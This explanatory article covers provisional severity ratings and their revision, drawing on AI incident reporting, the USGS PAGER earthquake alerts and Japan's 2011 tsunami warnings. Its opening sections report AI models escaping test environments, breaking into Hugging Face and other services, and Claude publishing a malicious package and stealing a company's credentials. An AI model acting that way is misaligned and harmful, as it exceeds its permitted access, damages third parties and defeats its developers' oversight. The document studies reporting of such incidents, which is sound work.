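# Provisional severity estimates in AI incident reporting and how to revise them

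## What a provisional severity estimate is

A provisional severity estimate is a rating of how bad an incident is, made while the evidence is incomplete and meant to be updated. Earthquake agencies publish such ratings soon after the shaking, drug regulators when the first reports of a side effect come in, and software security databases when a flaw becomes public. AI developers may now have to do the same when they tell a government, a victim or the public how serious an incident is.

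OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was in that position in July 2026. Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, had announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own and that, during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models had got out of the closed test environment and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's database. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another to store data, so its first disclosure had understated the extent of the incident.

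*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists users, victims, outside organisations, employees and the companies themselves as people who can report an AI incident. The report may go to a company, a government or an independent database. The EU AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, report "critical safety incidents". In California these reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers developers a confidential channel. OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of the Californian law, according to the San Francisco news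 site Mission Local.

The first report comes early because other people need the information. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, so Hugging Face was defending itself without knowing whose agent it faced. Some victims do not notice an intrusion at all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company discovered on 24 July that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. It notified them on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had detected anything, and by 30 July it was still trying to reach the third. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives another reason to report early: often nobody can tell whether an incident involved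 deception, or points to a greater danger, without the information that a report is meant to produce. Where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, the paper suggests sending a bare notice first and a thorough account afterwards. This is staged reporting, a duty to send an early, incomplete report and then fuller ones.

### Severity, likelihood, confidence and urgency

Severity is the amount of harm, including how many people and which systems are affected and how much money is lost. A severity scale divides it into a fixed set of levels with stated criteria. Likelihood is the probability that the harm has happened or will happen. Confidence is how firmly the evidence supports the rating. Two incidents can both be rated "moderate", one after a month of forensic work and the other after a phone call. Urgency is how soon somebody has to act.

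The *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, an OASIS standard that emergency services use for public warnings, has separate required fields for urgency, severity and certainty. The sender may enter "Unknown" in any of them. Severity runs from "Minor" to "Extreme", and certainty from "Unlikely" to "Observed", with the line between "Possible" and "Likely" at about 50%. A forecaster can therefore rate a storm's severity as "Extreme" even if the storm probably won't happen.

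The format has a gap that matters for AI incidents, though, because its certainty field applies to the event and not to the severity rating. A company that has clearly observed an intrusion but is guessing at the damage has no field in which to say so. The severity levels also don't fully separate severity from likelihood, since "Moderate" means a "possible" threat to life or property.

One of Anthropic's three incidents shows how much urgency, severity and confidence can diverge. Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python code, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used to gain further access. Urgency was extreme during that hour, but nobody knew there was an incident to rate. PyPI's security systems had removed the package long before Anthropic found the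 transcript. By then the danger to new downloaders was over, but the severity was as high as ever, and confidence in any estimate of it depended on whether someone could account for all 15 systems.

A severity rating can measure the harm an incident did or the harm it shows to be possible. Wei and Heim separate harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and from hazards, the underlying conditions that make either possible. In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena describe limited monetary harm and no physical injury, while OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Both can be right, because the incident would rate low on a scale of damage done and high on a scale of demonstrated capability. Nobody can check a first rating later unless it specifies which of the two it measures.

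The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, offers a partial remedy. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that one of its classification schemes labels each finding about an incident's causes as "known" or "potential", and editors can upgrade or downgrade the label. They also warn that even the developer may never learn the full extent of an incident, because logs may be missing or corrupt, customers may have altered the system, and some harms are hard to observe. Some severity ratings will therefore remain provisional permanently.

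### Why a rating changes

A revision is a published change to an earlier rating, either an upgrade or a downgrade. A withdrawal is a statement that the incident did not happen or does not count as one. The OASIS format has a message type for each, "Update" and "Cancel", and both refer back to the message they replace. Neither type records the sender's reason for the change, which could be any of four quite different ones.

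A severity estimate may change because more data has arrived, even if the incident itself has not changed. The four extra accounts in OpenAI's update are an example, because the models had already used them when OpenAI published its first findings.

The measuring method may have been biased, meaning that it errs in the same direction every time. If Anthropic had counted victims by counting complaints, it would have found none, and waiting another week for complaints would not have helped. It found the three organisations by reviewing 141,006 test runs instead. When a method turns out to be biased, every earlier rating that relied on it needs to be rechecked, including those that nobody has questioned.

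Sometimes an estimate becomes outdated because the incident grows. Even an accurate estimate of the PyPI case made ten minutes in would have been out of date by the end of the hour, which is a good reason to attach a time to every rating.

A severity rating can also change when someone reads the criteria differently, even if the facts of the incident stay the same. The three state laws cover a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena applied each element of that definition to the Hugging Face breach and found room for argument on every one. California's official decided the question one way, but another official or a later rule could produce the opposite result on the same facts. Ratings from before and after such a change are not comparable unless someone rates the old cases again.

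The number of revisions is a poor measure of how often an agency made mistakes. Their direction is more informative. If each first rating is a fair average of the possible outcomes, including any expected growth of the incident, then over many incidents the upgrades should add up to about as much as the downgrades. A long run of upgrades suggests that the first ratings are too low.

Over-alerting means rating or announcing an incident as worse than it turns out to be, including false alarms. Under-alerting means rating an incident as milder than it turns out to be, or failing to announce it. Both terms describe only the outcome, so judging whether the decision was a mistake requires a separate calculation.

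### When to alert

An alert threshold is the estimated severity or probability at which a warning or report goes out. The simplest rule for setting one comes from weather forecasting, and Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derive it from Aesop's fable. Let C be the cost of acting on an alert, L the loss that acting prevents, and p the probability of the severe outcome. Anyone who acts pays C, whatever happens. Anyone who does nothing pays L with probability p, so the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, which gives the rule:

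alert when p > C/L

In the fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60. The wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above C/L, which is 10%, and up to 90% of his cries may then be false.

If C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. Suppose there are 1,000 first reports of AI incidents. The probability of a severe outcome is 2% in 700 of them, 10% in 250, and 50% in 50. If those probabilities are accurate, about 64 incidents will turn out severe (14, 25 and 25 from the three groups). Four policies compare as follows.

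| Policy | Alerts | False alarms | Severe incidents missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0 | 0 | 64 | 1,280 |
| Alert only on the 50% cases | 50 | 25 | 39 | 830 |
| Alert above 5% | 300 | 250 | 14 | 580 |
| Always alert | 1,000 | 936 | 0 | 1,000 |

The rule leads to the least harm, even though five out of six of its alerts are false. An agency that cut its false alarms from 250 to 25 would look far more accurate but do more harm.

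Earthquake warning shows the same pattern on realistic data. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated an ideal system that is given an earthquake's final size and position the moment it starts. Even this system makes errors, because shaking at any one place varies around the forecast by a factor of about two. They considered a user who suffers damage once the ground accelerates at a fifth of the strength of gravity. If the user acts only when damage is at least 50% likely, 31% of alerts are false and 72% of damaging earthquakes come without an alert. If the user waits until damage is at least 90% likely, only 6% of alerts are false, but 98% of damaging earthquakes come without one. When damage costs 100 times as much as acting, a 50% threshold saves the user 28% of the losses, and a 5% threshold saves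 80%, although 79% of its alerts are false.

The rule minimises the average loss, but an agency may care more about the worst case. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) worked through a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with C a tenth of L. Average losses were lowest when warnings went out on 8% of the days on which nothing happened, while the best rate for limiting extreme total losses was 23%. That supports accepting even more false alarms. However, Stephenson also found that forecasts generally lose skill as events get rarer and more extreme, and that a system then has a lower average loss than doing nothing only if it warns much less often than the events occur. A 5% threshold is useful only if events given a 5% probability happen about one time in twenty. That is a large assumption for a new kind of AI incident, because the estimate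 has no track record behind it.

The rule also treats each alert in isolation. People who have sat through many false alarms may ignore the next, and Roulston and Smith show how much this could matter in theory. They assume that the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so everyone responds if warnings are issued only when the event is certain, and nobody responds if warnings are constant. With forecast probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a very small C/L, the best threshold rises from near zero to about 58%. However, when high-probability forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%. Roulston and Smith concede that people's real response to false alarms is poorly understood. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes a similar loss of trust in its calculation,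 along with losses that compound from one event to the next.

The rule also doesn't allow for corrections that fail to arrive. A wrong provisional rating does less damage if the update reaches everyone who saw the original, but that isn't guaranteed. Anthropic could not reach one of its three organisations even with the first notice. In the OASIS format, a warning's expiry time is optional. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient decides when the warning has lapsed, so some can keep using an old rating long after its author has dropped it.

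C and L also differ between recipients. Getting under a desk costs almost nothing, whereas an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor shortens the reactor's life and, according to Minson and colleagues, costs more than $250 million. A yes-or-no alert applies the same ratio of C to L to both. Roulston and Smith therefore prefer that forecasters publish the probability and let users decide, which supports stating confidence alongside any severity rating.

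Some actions cannot be undone, and for these C is larger than the immediate expense. Taking such an action on a first estimate removes the chance to decide again on a better one, so it calls for a higher threshold than a reversible action. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could still have restored the model if the first estimate had proved too high, which would have been impossible if it had deleted the model.

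## Earthquake loss alerts: the USGS PAGER system

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has published provisional severity estimates for earthquakes worldwide since 2010. Its PAGER system estimates deaths and economic losses within about half an hour of the shaking, before anyone has counted either. Governments and aid agencies eventually count both, so there is a long record of first estimates to compare with those counts.

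### Why the first magnitude is provisional

Every PAGER estimate depends on the earthquake's magnitude, and the first magnitude uses only part of the data. For a large earthquake outside the United States, the USGS releases a first magnitude within about 20 minutes, using the signals that the closest seismic stations send in real time. Some of the waves used to calculate magnitude take more than an hour to reach distant stations, so extra staff or computing power could not get them into the first estimate. Some partner networks also send their recordings several minutes late, and some recordings arrive days later.

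The USGS usually has two opportunities to revise the magnitude of a significant earthquake. The first comes within a few hours, once most of the real-time data are in and the slower, more sophisticated calculations have finished. The second comes days or weeks later, when analysts review the earthquake for the permanent catalogue and consider other agencies' magnitudes. In California, Utah, Alaska and the Pacific Northwest, the USGS may also revise a magnitude within minutes, because computers there sometimes release one before a person has reviewed it. The USGS occasionally recalculates the magnitudes of historic earthquakes when a better method appears.

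Early magnitude estimates can change substantially. After the earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025, an early notice, *(M8.0) off the east coast of the Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia* (2025), gave a magnitude of 8.0, and a revised notice, *(M8.7) off the east coast of the Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia* (2025), gave 8.7. The figure is now 8.8, making the earthquake the sixth largest recorded by instruments, according to Yin, Allstadt and colleagues (2026) in *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake*. They note that few data from near the source were publicly available at the time. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an 8.8 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as an 8.0.

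### From a magnitude to a colour

The USGS began building PAGER in 2005, after the Sumatra earthquake and tsunami of December 2004. Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues describe how the system turns a seismic signal into a severity level in *Impact-Based Earthquake Alerts with the U.S. Geological Survey's PAGER System*. The calculation starts with the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. Depth matters a great deal because a deep earthquake shakes the surface less than a shallow one of the same size. The USGS's *PAGER FAQ* gives the example of an earthquake at 50 km that the first report places at 10 km. This error would make the loss estimate too high.

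A separate USGS program, ShakeMap, then estimates how hard the ground shook at each place. It uses equations that predict how shaking weakens with distance, along with any available instrument readings and reports from the public. For earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, it also needs the location of the stretch of fault that broke, because the strongest shaking can be far from the epicentre. Locating that stretch quickly takes an expert, so the first map often omits it.

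PAGER lays the shaking map over a population grid of one-kilometre squares and counts the people at each level of shaking. For the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023, it estimated that about 7.1 million people were in areas of "very strong" shaking, 1.2 million in "severe" and 710,000 in "violent". The grid doesn't account for the time of day, although an earthquake can kill far more people when they are asleep in weak houses than when they are out in the fields.

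The loss model estimates deaths from those counts. It uses a death rate for each level of shaking in each country, which the USGS derived from about 6,000 earthquakes between 1973 and 2007. For countries with few deadly earthquakes on record, it uses rates from similar countries. In effect, the model multiplies each rate by the number of people exposed to that level of shaking and adds up the results. A second model estimates economic losses in the same way. According to the FAQ, the estimated death toll is within a factor of five to ten of the actual toll on average, and somewhat closer for the deadliest earthquakes. The estimates leave out landslides, fires and tsunamis, but PAGER mentions them in a note if the area has a history of them.

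The last step converts the estimates into one of four levels, with the boundaries that USGS's *LossPAGER Product Documentation* sets out.

| Level | Estimated deaths | Estimated economic loss | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | Under $1 million | Little or none |
| Yellow | 1–99 | $1 million to $100 million | Regional |
| Orange | 100–999 | $100 million to $1 billion | National |
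| Red | 1,000 or more | Over $1 billion | International |

PAGER assigns one colour for estimated deaths and another for estimated economic losses, and uses the higher of the two as the overall alert. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, which killed nearly 400 people, rated orange for deaths and red for losses, so its overall alert was red. The thresholds for red are 1,000 deaths and $1 billion in losses, but the USGS denies that this equates 1,000 lives with $1 billion. It chose both thresholds based on the kind of response past earthquakes had needed.

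The colour is based on the median estimate, which the true loss is equally likely to be above or below. PAGER also shows a histogram with the probability of each range of losses. A month after the earthquake in Türkiye, USGS (2023) gave a 10% chance of 100 to 1,000 deaths, a 28% chance of 1,000 to 10,000, a 36% chance of 10,000 to 100,000, and a 25% chance of more than 100,000. The histogram therefore shows the level of confidence in the severity rating itself, and the OASIS warning format has no field for this.

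Each alert also has a version number and creation time, and the USGS tells users to look for the latest version. The alert for the earthquake in Türkiye went through at least 16 versions, the sixteenth more than six weeks after the event. The web page always shows the current version, but the USGS sends a new notification only for changes that users would need to know about. A person who relies on an old email may therefore have an out-of-date estimate, though the version number makes that easy to check.

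### The hold on orange and red alerts

PAGER sends green and yellow alerts automatically. If the first result is orange or red, it pages an expert, who holds the alert for about 10 to 20 minutes, and sometimes longer, until the estimates of magnitude, location and depth stabilize. The expert also checks that the program is using suitable equations for the region, because the same magnitude produces different shaking in different kinds of crust.

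In the meantime, important users get a "pending" message warning them that a potentially serious earthquake is under review. According to the FAQ, PAGER also immediately sends out the number of people at each level of shaking, without a loss estimate. This is a small example of staged reporting because recipients learn that something big has happened before they get a severity rating.

Wald and colleagues judged that a short delay does less harm than a premature red alert. That is plausible for PAGER's users, who decide whether to send money and rescue teams to another country, because the teams take hours to get there. Experts would have no time to check a phone alert that has to arrive before the shaking. PAGER also holds only high ratings for review, so if an early error makes a disaster look like a yellow event, the alert goes out unchecked and stays yellow until better data raise the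 level.

### How often the colour was right

Wald and colleagues reviewed the alerts that PAGER issued from September 2010 to June 2011. PAGER analysed 746 earthquakes in those months and rated 707 of them green. The reviewers compared the alert level with the losses reported later for 16 alerts at yellow or above.

| | Right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Final level | 9 | 6 | 1 |

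No alert was wrong by more than one level, and some of the errors must have been smaller than they look, because an estimate of 90 deaths is yellow and one of 110 is orange. Still, the first level was wrong more often than it was right, and it was too high as often as it was too low. Revision nearly eliminated the under-alerts but left one more over-alert than before, so most of the errors in the final levels were over-alerts.

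Sixteen alerts are too few to measure PAGER's accuracy precisely. If it got the final level right nine times out of 16, its true success rate could be anywhere between about a third and three quarters. The paper also doesn't explain why only 16 alerts were scored when 39 earthquakes in the period rated yellow or above. If the other 23 had no recorded losses, including them would make PAGER look much more prone to over-alerting.

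The hold doesn't catch every error either. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake at Van in eastern Turkey in October 2011, PAGER issued its first alert at 27 minutes, red for both deaths and economic losses. A day later, better shaking data lowered the death alert to orange, which matched the eventual toll. Turkish researchers had made a more accurate rapid estimate, helped by better information about the earthquake and local buildings. Wald and colleagues reviewed PAGER's worst alerts and found that the most damaging cause of error was a poor choice of equations for predicting shaking, followed by wrong depths, wrong locations near cities, and first magnitudes that were too high. Waiting for data corrects a wrong depth, but the choice of equations was a flaw in the method, so the USGS changed how the program selects them.

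Later evaluations cover many more earthquakes in less detail. Corrette, Marano and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts*, found that PAGER gave the right alert level for most earthquakes with few deaths, that its estimates were within a factor of ten for those with many, and that the estimates improved as better shaking maps came in. Jaiswal (2026), in the presentation *PAGER 2.0*, counts 10,513 alerts from September 2010 to December 2025, of which 10,063 were green, 333 yellow, 72 orange and 45 red. Jaiswal puts PAGER's accuracy at 95% and attributes this mainly to its ability to separate earthquakes with little or no impact from the others.

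Almost 96% of the alerts were green, so a system that rated every earthquake green would probably also score about 95%, and it would miss every disaster. PAGER's 95% is good evidence that a green rating is reliable, which is very useful to an agency that would otherwise wake its staff for every magnitude 8 earthquake in the remote ocean. But it is little help in judging whether an orange alert should have been yellow or red. The estimates of financial losses are even harder to judge because, as Jaiswal notes, authoritative figures for actual losses are scarce and some appear to be biased.

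### Haiti, 2021

On 14 August 2021 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck western Haiti, and PAGER issued a red alert. Its median estimate was nearly 30,000 deaths, and the eventual count was about 2,200, as Wald, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrated Strategies for Enhanced Rapid Earthquake Shaking, Ground Failure, and Impact Estimation*. The alert level was correct, but the median estimate was about 13 times too high, which exceeds the factor of ten that the USGS considers normal.

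PAGER's red level has no upper limit, so its red alert for Haiti would have been correct with an estimate of 2,000 deaths or of 200,000. The magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 also received a red alert, and AHA Centre's *Situation Update 10* (2025) reports 3,757 deaths there by 22 April. A scale with an open top level will always look accurate for the worst events, and users who need to know how bad a disaster is within that level have to use the histogram.

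The histogram for Haiti was more consistent with the actual death toll than the median was. A few days after the earthquake, Scientific American's *The True Haiti Earthquake Death Toll Is Much Worse* (2021) reported PAGER's probabilities as 35% for 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and 32% for more than 100,000. This left a probability of about one in three for fewer than 10,000 deaths, so it was not very surprising that the true figure fell in that range.

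But the article told readers that the true death toll was probably at least five to 50 times higher than the official count, which was then around 2,000. David Wald of the USGS, one of PAGER's developers, told the magazine that the losses would be much worse than the first reports, but conceded that the model might be overestimating them. It was reasonable to expect the count to grow, since landslides had cut off villages and the official figure covered only the bodies found so far. The model's estimate was also hard to trust, because the USGS had data from only two of the perhaps six or seven instruments in Haiti of the kind that ShakeMap needs. The death toll of Haiti's 2010 earthquake, one of the events the model would have to learn from, was also unknown, with estimates ranging from 100,000 to 320,000.

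How much the overestimate mattered depended on the decision being made. Wald pointed out that search and rescue must begin within hours, using uncertain numbers, whereas a decision about sending $1 billion in aid can wait for better ones. The red alert was enough for rescue teams, but a planner who used the median estimate to order supplies would have ordered far too much.

### Türkiye, 2023

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Türkiye and northern Syria, along with many aftershocks. PAGER rates each earthquake separately and doesn't account for buildings that one shock weakens and the next brings down. Goldberg, Taymaz and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid characterization of the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, earthquake sequence*, concluded that PAGER had probably underestimated the impact of the sequence as a whole. They suggested giving it a combined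 map of the strongest shaking each place had felt during the sequence. With that map, the final estimate would have been 30,000 deaths and $51 billion in losses.

More than 50,000 people died in Türkiye alone, so the estimate from the combined map would still have been too low, but well within PAGER's usual error. The problem came from treating a connected series of events as separate incidents, so more data about the first earthquake would not have fixed it. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure raises a similar question, because the intrusions at Hugging Face and four other services could count as one incident or five, and the severity rating depends on which.

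The USGS also has a policy of leaving reported deaths out of PAGER's estimates, even when it updates an alert with better information about the earthquake. A month after this earthquake, the updated histogram still gave a 38% chance of fewer than 10,000 deaths, although the authorities had already counted far more. Two weeks later, in USGS's *M 7.8, Pazarcik earthquake, Kahramanmaras earthquake sequence* (2023), the figure was 37%. According to the FAQ, death counts climb slowly for days, weeks or even months, whereas PAGER estimates the final total. The USGS uses the reported losses more than a year later to recalibrate the model for that country. This policy keeps the estimate independent of the news, which is useful in the first hours, but a month later it means publishing probabilities that everyone knows are wrong.

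### The argument for starting low

Wald and colleagues prefer a first estimate that is too low to one that is too high. Many users have asked to be notified only above a certain level. If the first magnitude is too low, these users hear nothing until it is raised a few minutes later, so the first alert they get is the correct one. The short delay normally leaves them no worse off. If the first estimate is too high, organisations may start mobilising, and may continue if they don't see the downgrade or have no other information that contradicts the original estimate.

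The results from 2010–2011 fit this argument, since revision corrected most of the ratings that were too low and hardly any that were too high. But the argument depends on the upgrade coming within minutes. It doesn't apply when a rating stays too low for a day, or when even a few minutes' delay can be fatal, which is why Japan's tsunami forecasters now make the opposite choice. It also assumes that people see only the alerts they have asked for. Anyone who checks the public web page will see a yellow rating, and may conclude that little has happened and not check again.

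An agency that deliberately starts low will also repeatedly upgrade its ratings, and experienced users will learn to add something to every first figure. Wald and colleagues saw this problem and wanted the first alerts to be more cautious without making the estimates generally too low. The expert hold partly achieves this by delaying a high rating until there is better evidence for it, without changing the estimate itself.

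### Updating with early death counts

PAGER could use early death counts if it accounted for the counts being incomplete. *An efficient Bayesian framework for updating PAGER loss estimates* (Noh, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this with Bayesian updating. The method starts with PAGER's own estimate as the prior, which is a range of possible values with a probability for each. It adjusts those probabilities as deaths are reported, giving more weight to whichever is more precise, the estimate or the reported counts.

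The method can't use the raw count directly, because it is nearly always too low at first. In Türkiye the count was 1,651 about a day after the earthquake, according to Jaiswal, or around a thirtieth of the final toll. The method therefore projects a final total from how the count is growing, and gives this projection its own uncertainty.

A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. PAGER's errors are multiplicative, so it is convenient to work in powers of ten (log10 units), where 3 stands for 1,000 deaths and 4 for 10,000. Suppose the prior is 4.5 ± 0.8, which means a median of about 32,000 deaths, with a two-in-three chance that the truth is between 5,000 and 200,000. Suppose also that the projection from early reports is 3.5 ± 0.4, or about 3,200 deaths. The weight of each estimate is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

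weight of the prior = 1/0.8² = 1.56

weight of the reports = 1/0.4² = 6.25

combined estimate = (1.56 × 4.5 + 6.25 × 3.5) / (1.56 + 6.25) = 3.7

combined uncertainty = 1/√(1.56 + 6.25) = 0.36

The new median is 10 to the power of 3.7, or about 5,000 deaths, with a two-in-three chance that the true toll is between 2,200 and 11,400. The reports have half the standard deviation of the prior, so they get four times the weight. The probability of more than 10,000 deaths drops from 73% to 20%, while the probability of more than 1,000 stays at about 97%. The alert therefore stays red, and its colour does not show that the estimate has fallen by a factor of six. When the next day's reports arrive, 3.7 ± 0.36 becomes the prior and the calculation is repeated.

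An analyst can give the reports too much weight. If five newspapers repeat one official figure and the analyst enters it as five independent reports, the reports' uncertainty shrinks from 0.4 to 0.18 without any new information, and the combined estimate falls to about 3,500 deaths. The estimate would also fall if a government hid deaths or nobody could reach a region. Wald, Xu and colleagues point out that an absence of reported deaths is weaker evidence than a report of some deaths.

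The updating method has done well in tests. In Noh and colleagues' three example earthquakes, it brought the alert to the correct level within the first day. *Near real-time updating of pager loss estimates* (Engler, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) deliberately started from alerts that were wrong by two levels, and the method still reached the correct level within 24 hours. These tests used past earthquakes, for which the reports were already available. *Operational Testing of an Efficient Bayesian Framework for Updating Pager Fatality Estimates* (Engler, Noh and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in real time, without publishing the output, on earthquakes in Greece and Croatia in late 2020. In both cases, the median estimate moved quickly to the actual number of deaths and the histogram narrowed.

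Even so, the updating doesn't appear to be part of the routine public alert. By 2022 the USGS could do it by hand, but doing it routinely would require analysts on duty around the clock to collect death reports and judge which ones to believe. Wang, Engler and colleagues (2024), in *Near-real-time earthquake-induced fatality estimation*, used language models to extract the figures from social media posts in several languages. This was faster than the USGS's manual searches and about as accurate. Jaiswal's timetable for PAGER 2.0, a successor that will estimate damage district by district, runs to December 2027 and doesn't include updating with reported deaths.

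Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with statistics. Economic losses aren't reported in real time as deaths are, so an update could change the death estimate and leave the economic estimate unchanged. Engler and colleagues also list the unsettled question of how large a change has to be before the USGS should notify everyone again.

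## Japan's tsunami warning of March 2011 and the rules that replaced it

PAGER's developers prefer to start with a low estimate because an upgrade normally follows within minutes. Tsunami forecasters in Japan may not have time to wait for an upgrade, because large earthquakes often strike close to the coast and the first waves can reach land almost at once. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) therefore issues its first warning about three minutes after the shaking begins. On 11 March 2011, that warning greatly underestimated the tsunami, which left about 20,000 people dead or missing. Since 2013, JMA has deliberately started with a high estimate whenever it suspects a giant earthquake.

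### The afternoon of 11 March

Three minutes is too short to simulate a tsunami from scratch. JMA therefore keeps a database of more than 100,000 simulations, run in advance for earthquakes of various magnitudes and locations. When an earthquake happens, the system calculates its location and magnitude, finds the closest match, and looks up a wave height for each of 66 stretches of coast, so a wrong magnitude makes every height wrong.

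The earthquake began at 14:46. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) gives the first magnitude estimate as 7.9. Researchers had been expecting an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area, so the figure looked right to the staff on duty. They issued the first warning at 14:49 and raised it twice in the next 41 minutes.

| Warning | Evidence | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima | Aomori (Pacific coast) |
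|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49 | Magnitude 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m | 1 m |
| 15:14 | Offshore GPS buoy | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:30 | Offshore GPS buoys | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | 8 m |

Both upgrades were based on measurements of the sea. At about 15:10, a buoy 10 km off the city of Kamaishi recorded a sudden rise in the water. Ozaki (2011), in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, notes that such buoys registered the steep rise only five to ten minutes before large waves reached the shore, and that the first arrived at around 15:30. People in Miyagi therefore had about 15 minutes between the forecast of more than 10 m and the first large waves. In Iwate and Fukushima, that forecast came at about the same time as the waves. Surveyors later found traces of water up to 16 m high near the tide gauge at Ofunato in Iwate, where the first forecast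 had been 3 m.

According to its 2013 account, JMA calculated a magnitude of 8.8 about 50 minutes after the earthquake, but Ozaki puts the calculation at 17:30. JMA published the figure at 17:48 and raised it to 9.0 on 13 March. Neither figure led to a change in the warnings, because JMA had already raised its forecasts using buoy data. JMA raised or extended its warnings seven times in about 12 hours before it lowered any of them.

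### Why the first magnitude was too low

The fast method measures the largest movement in seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds, the period being the time from one peak to the next. A giant earthquake breaks a much longer stretch of fault than a large one, but most of the difference shows up in waves with periods of tens or hundreds of seconds. Its short-period waves are almost the same size as those of a smaller earthquake, so above a certain size the fast magnitude stops rising, an effect seismologists call saturation. *Tsunami Warning Improvement*, by Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues, puts this limit at around 8.0 for JMA's fast magnitude. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 45 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.9.

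Cyranoski also reports, in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*, that the system took its readings in the first minute of the earthquake, and that the shaking continued for more than two minutes after that while the tsunami gained energy. Part of the error therefore arose because the event grew after the readings were taken, although a longer recording of the same short-period waves would still have saturated.

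Saturation differs from ordinary measurement error because forecasters know its direction in advance. A reading near 8 could come from an earthquake of magnitude 8 or of magnitude 9, so it is best read as a lower bound. Adding a fixed correction wouldn't help, since it would turn every true 8 into a 9. But a forecaster who sees such a reading knows that any large revision will probably be upward, and can allow for that in the first warning. (Fast estimates can also err high for other reasons: in October 2026 JMA's separate earthquake alert system gave a magnitude of 9.9 to a 6.9 earthquake, which News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* traces to a programming defect and a mistake during an update.)

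JMA had a better method, which calculates the moment magnitude from long-period waves. It needs ten minutes of recordings and normally produces an estimate after about 15 minutes. That day the shaking exceeded the range of most of Japan's broadband seismometers, the instruments that record those waves. The agency had to use recordings from overseas instead, which is why the 8.8 estimate came so late.

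Better evidence existed within those 15 minutes. Pressure sensors on the seabed registered a large change in sea level about 15 minutes after the earthquake, but JMA had no procedure for using them to update a warning. Segawa reports in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings* that JMA's Matsushiro observatory, which normally estimates the size of overseas earthquakes, had a magnitude of 8.9 after seven minutes and 9.0 after ten, 18 minutes before the first upgrade. An official told the newspaper that JMA could not have used the figure even if the agency had known about it, because the observatory's estimates for Japanese earthquakes were not part of the routine.

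JMA had some reason to be cautious about the Matsushiro estimate. The method has large margins of error, and an agency that always adopts the most alarming estimate will often be wrong. But JMA had not decided beforehand how much weight to give the estimate, and ten minutes into a disaster was too late to work it out. In June 2011 it added the Matsushiro estimates to its procedure.

### What people on the coast heard

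Many coastal towns had seawalls, and a forecast of 3 m encouraged people to compare the two heights. *「津波警報の発表基準等と情報文のあり方に関する検討会」における意見*, which records opinions from the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA)'s expert panel on warnings, includes a comment that many people had thought the sea defences would keep them safe from a 3 m wave. At a press conference in August 2011, Akira Nagai, who headed JMA's earthquake and tsunami observations division, conceded that the forecast "led to a slow evacuation". JMA's 2013 account was more cautious, suggesting only that the forecast may have delayed evacuation. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many people delayed, so the size of the effect is unclear.

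JMA also announced wave heights as its gauges recorded them, however small. One bulletin gave an initial observation of 0.2 m, which may have been accurate, but the first wave of a tsunami is often much smaller than later ones. People who had heard a forecast of 3 m could easily conclude that it had been a false alarm, and JMA believes this may have led some to delay or break off their evacuation. People may likewise take an early measurement of a growing incident as a downgrade, even when none was intended.

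The upgrades could not fully repair this damage. Segawa reports that some regions never learned of them, because the earthquake had disrupted communication lines.

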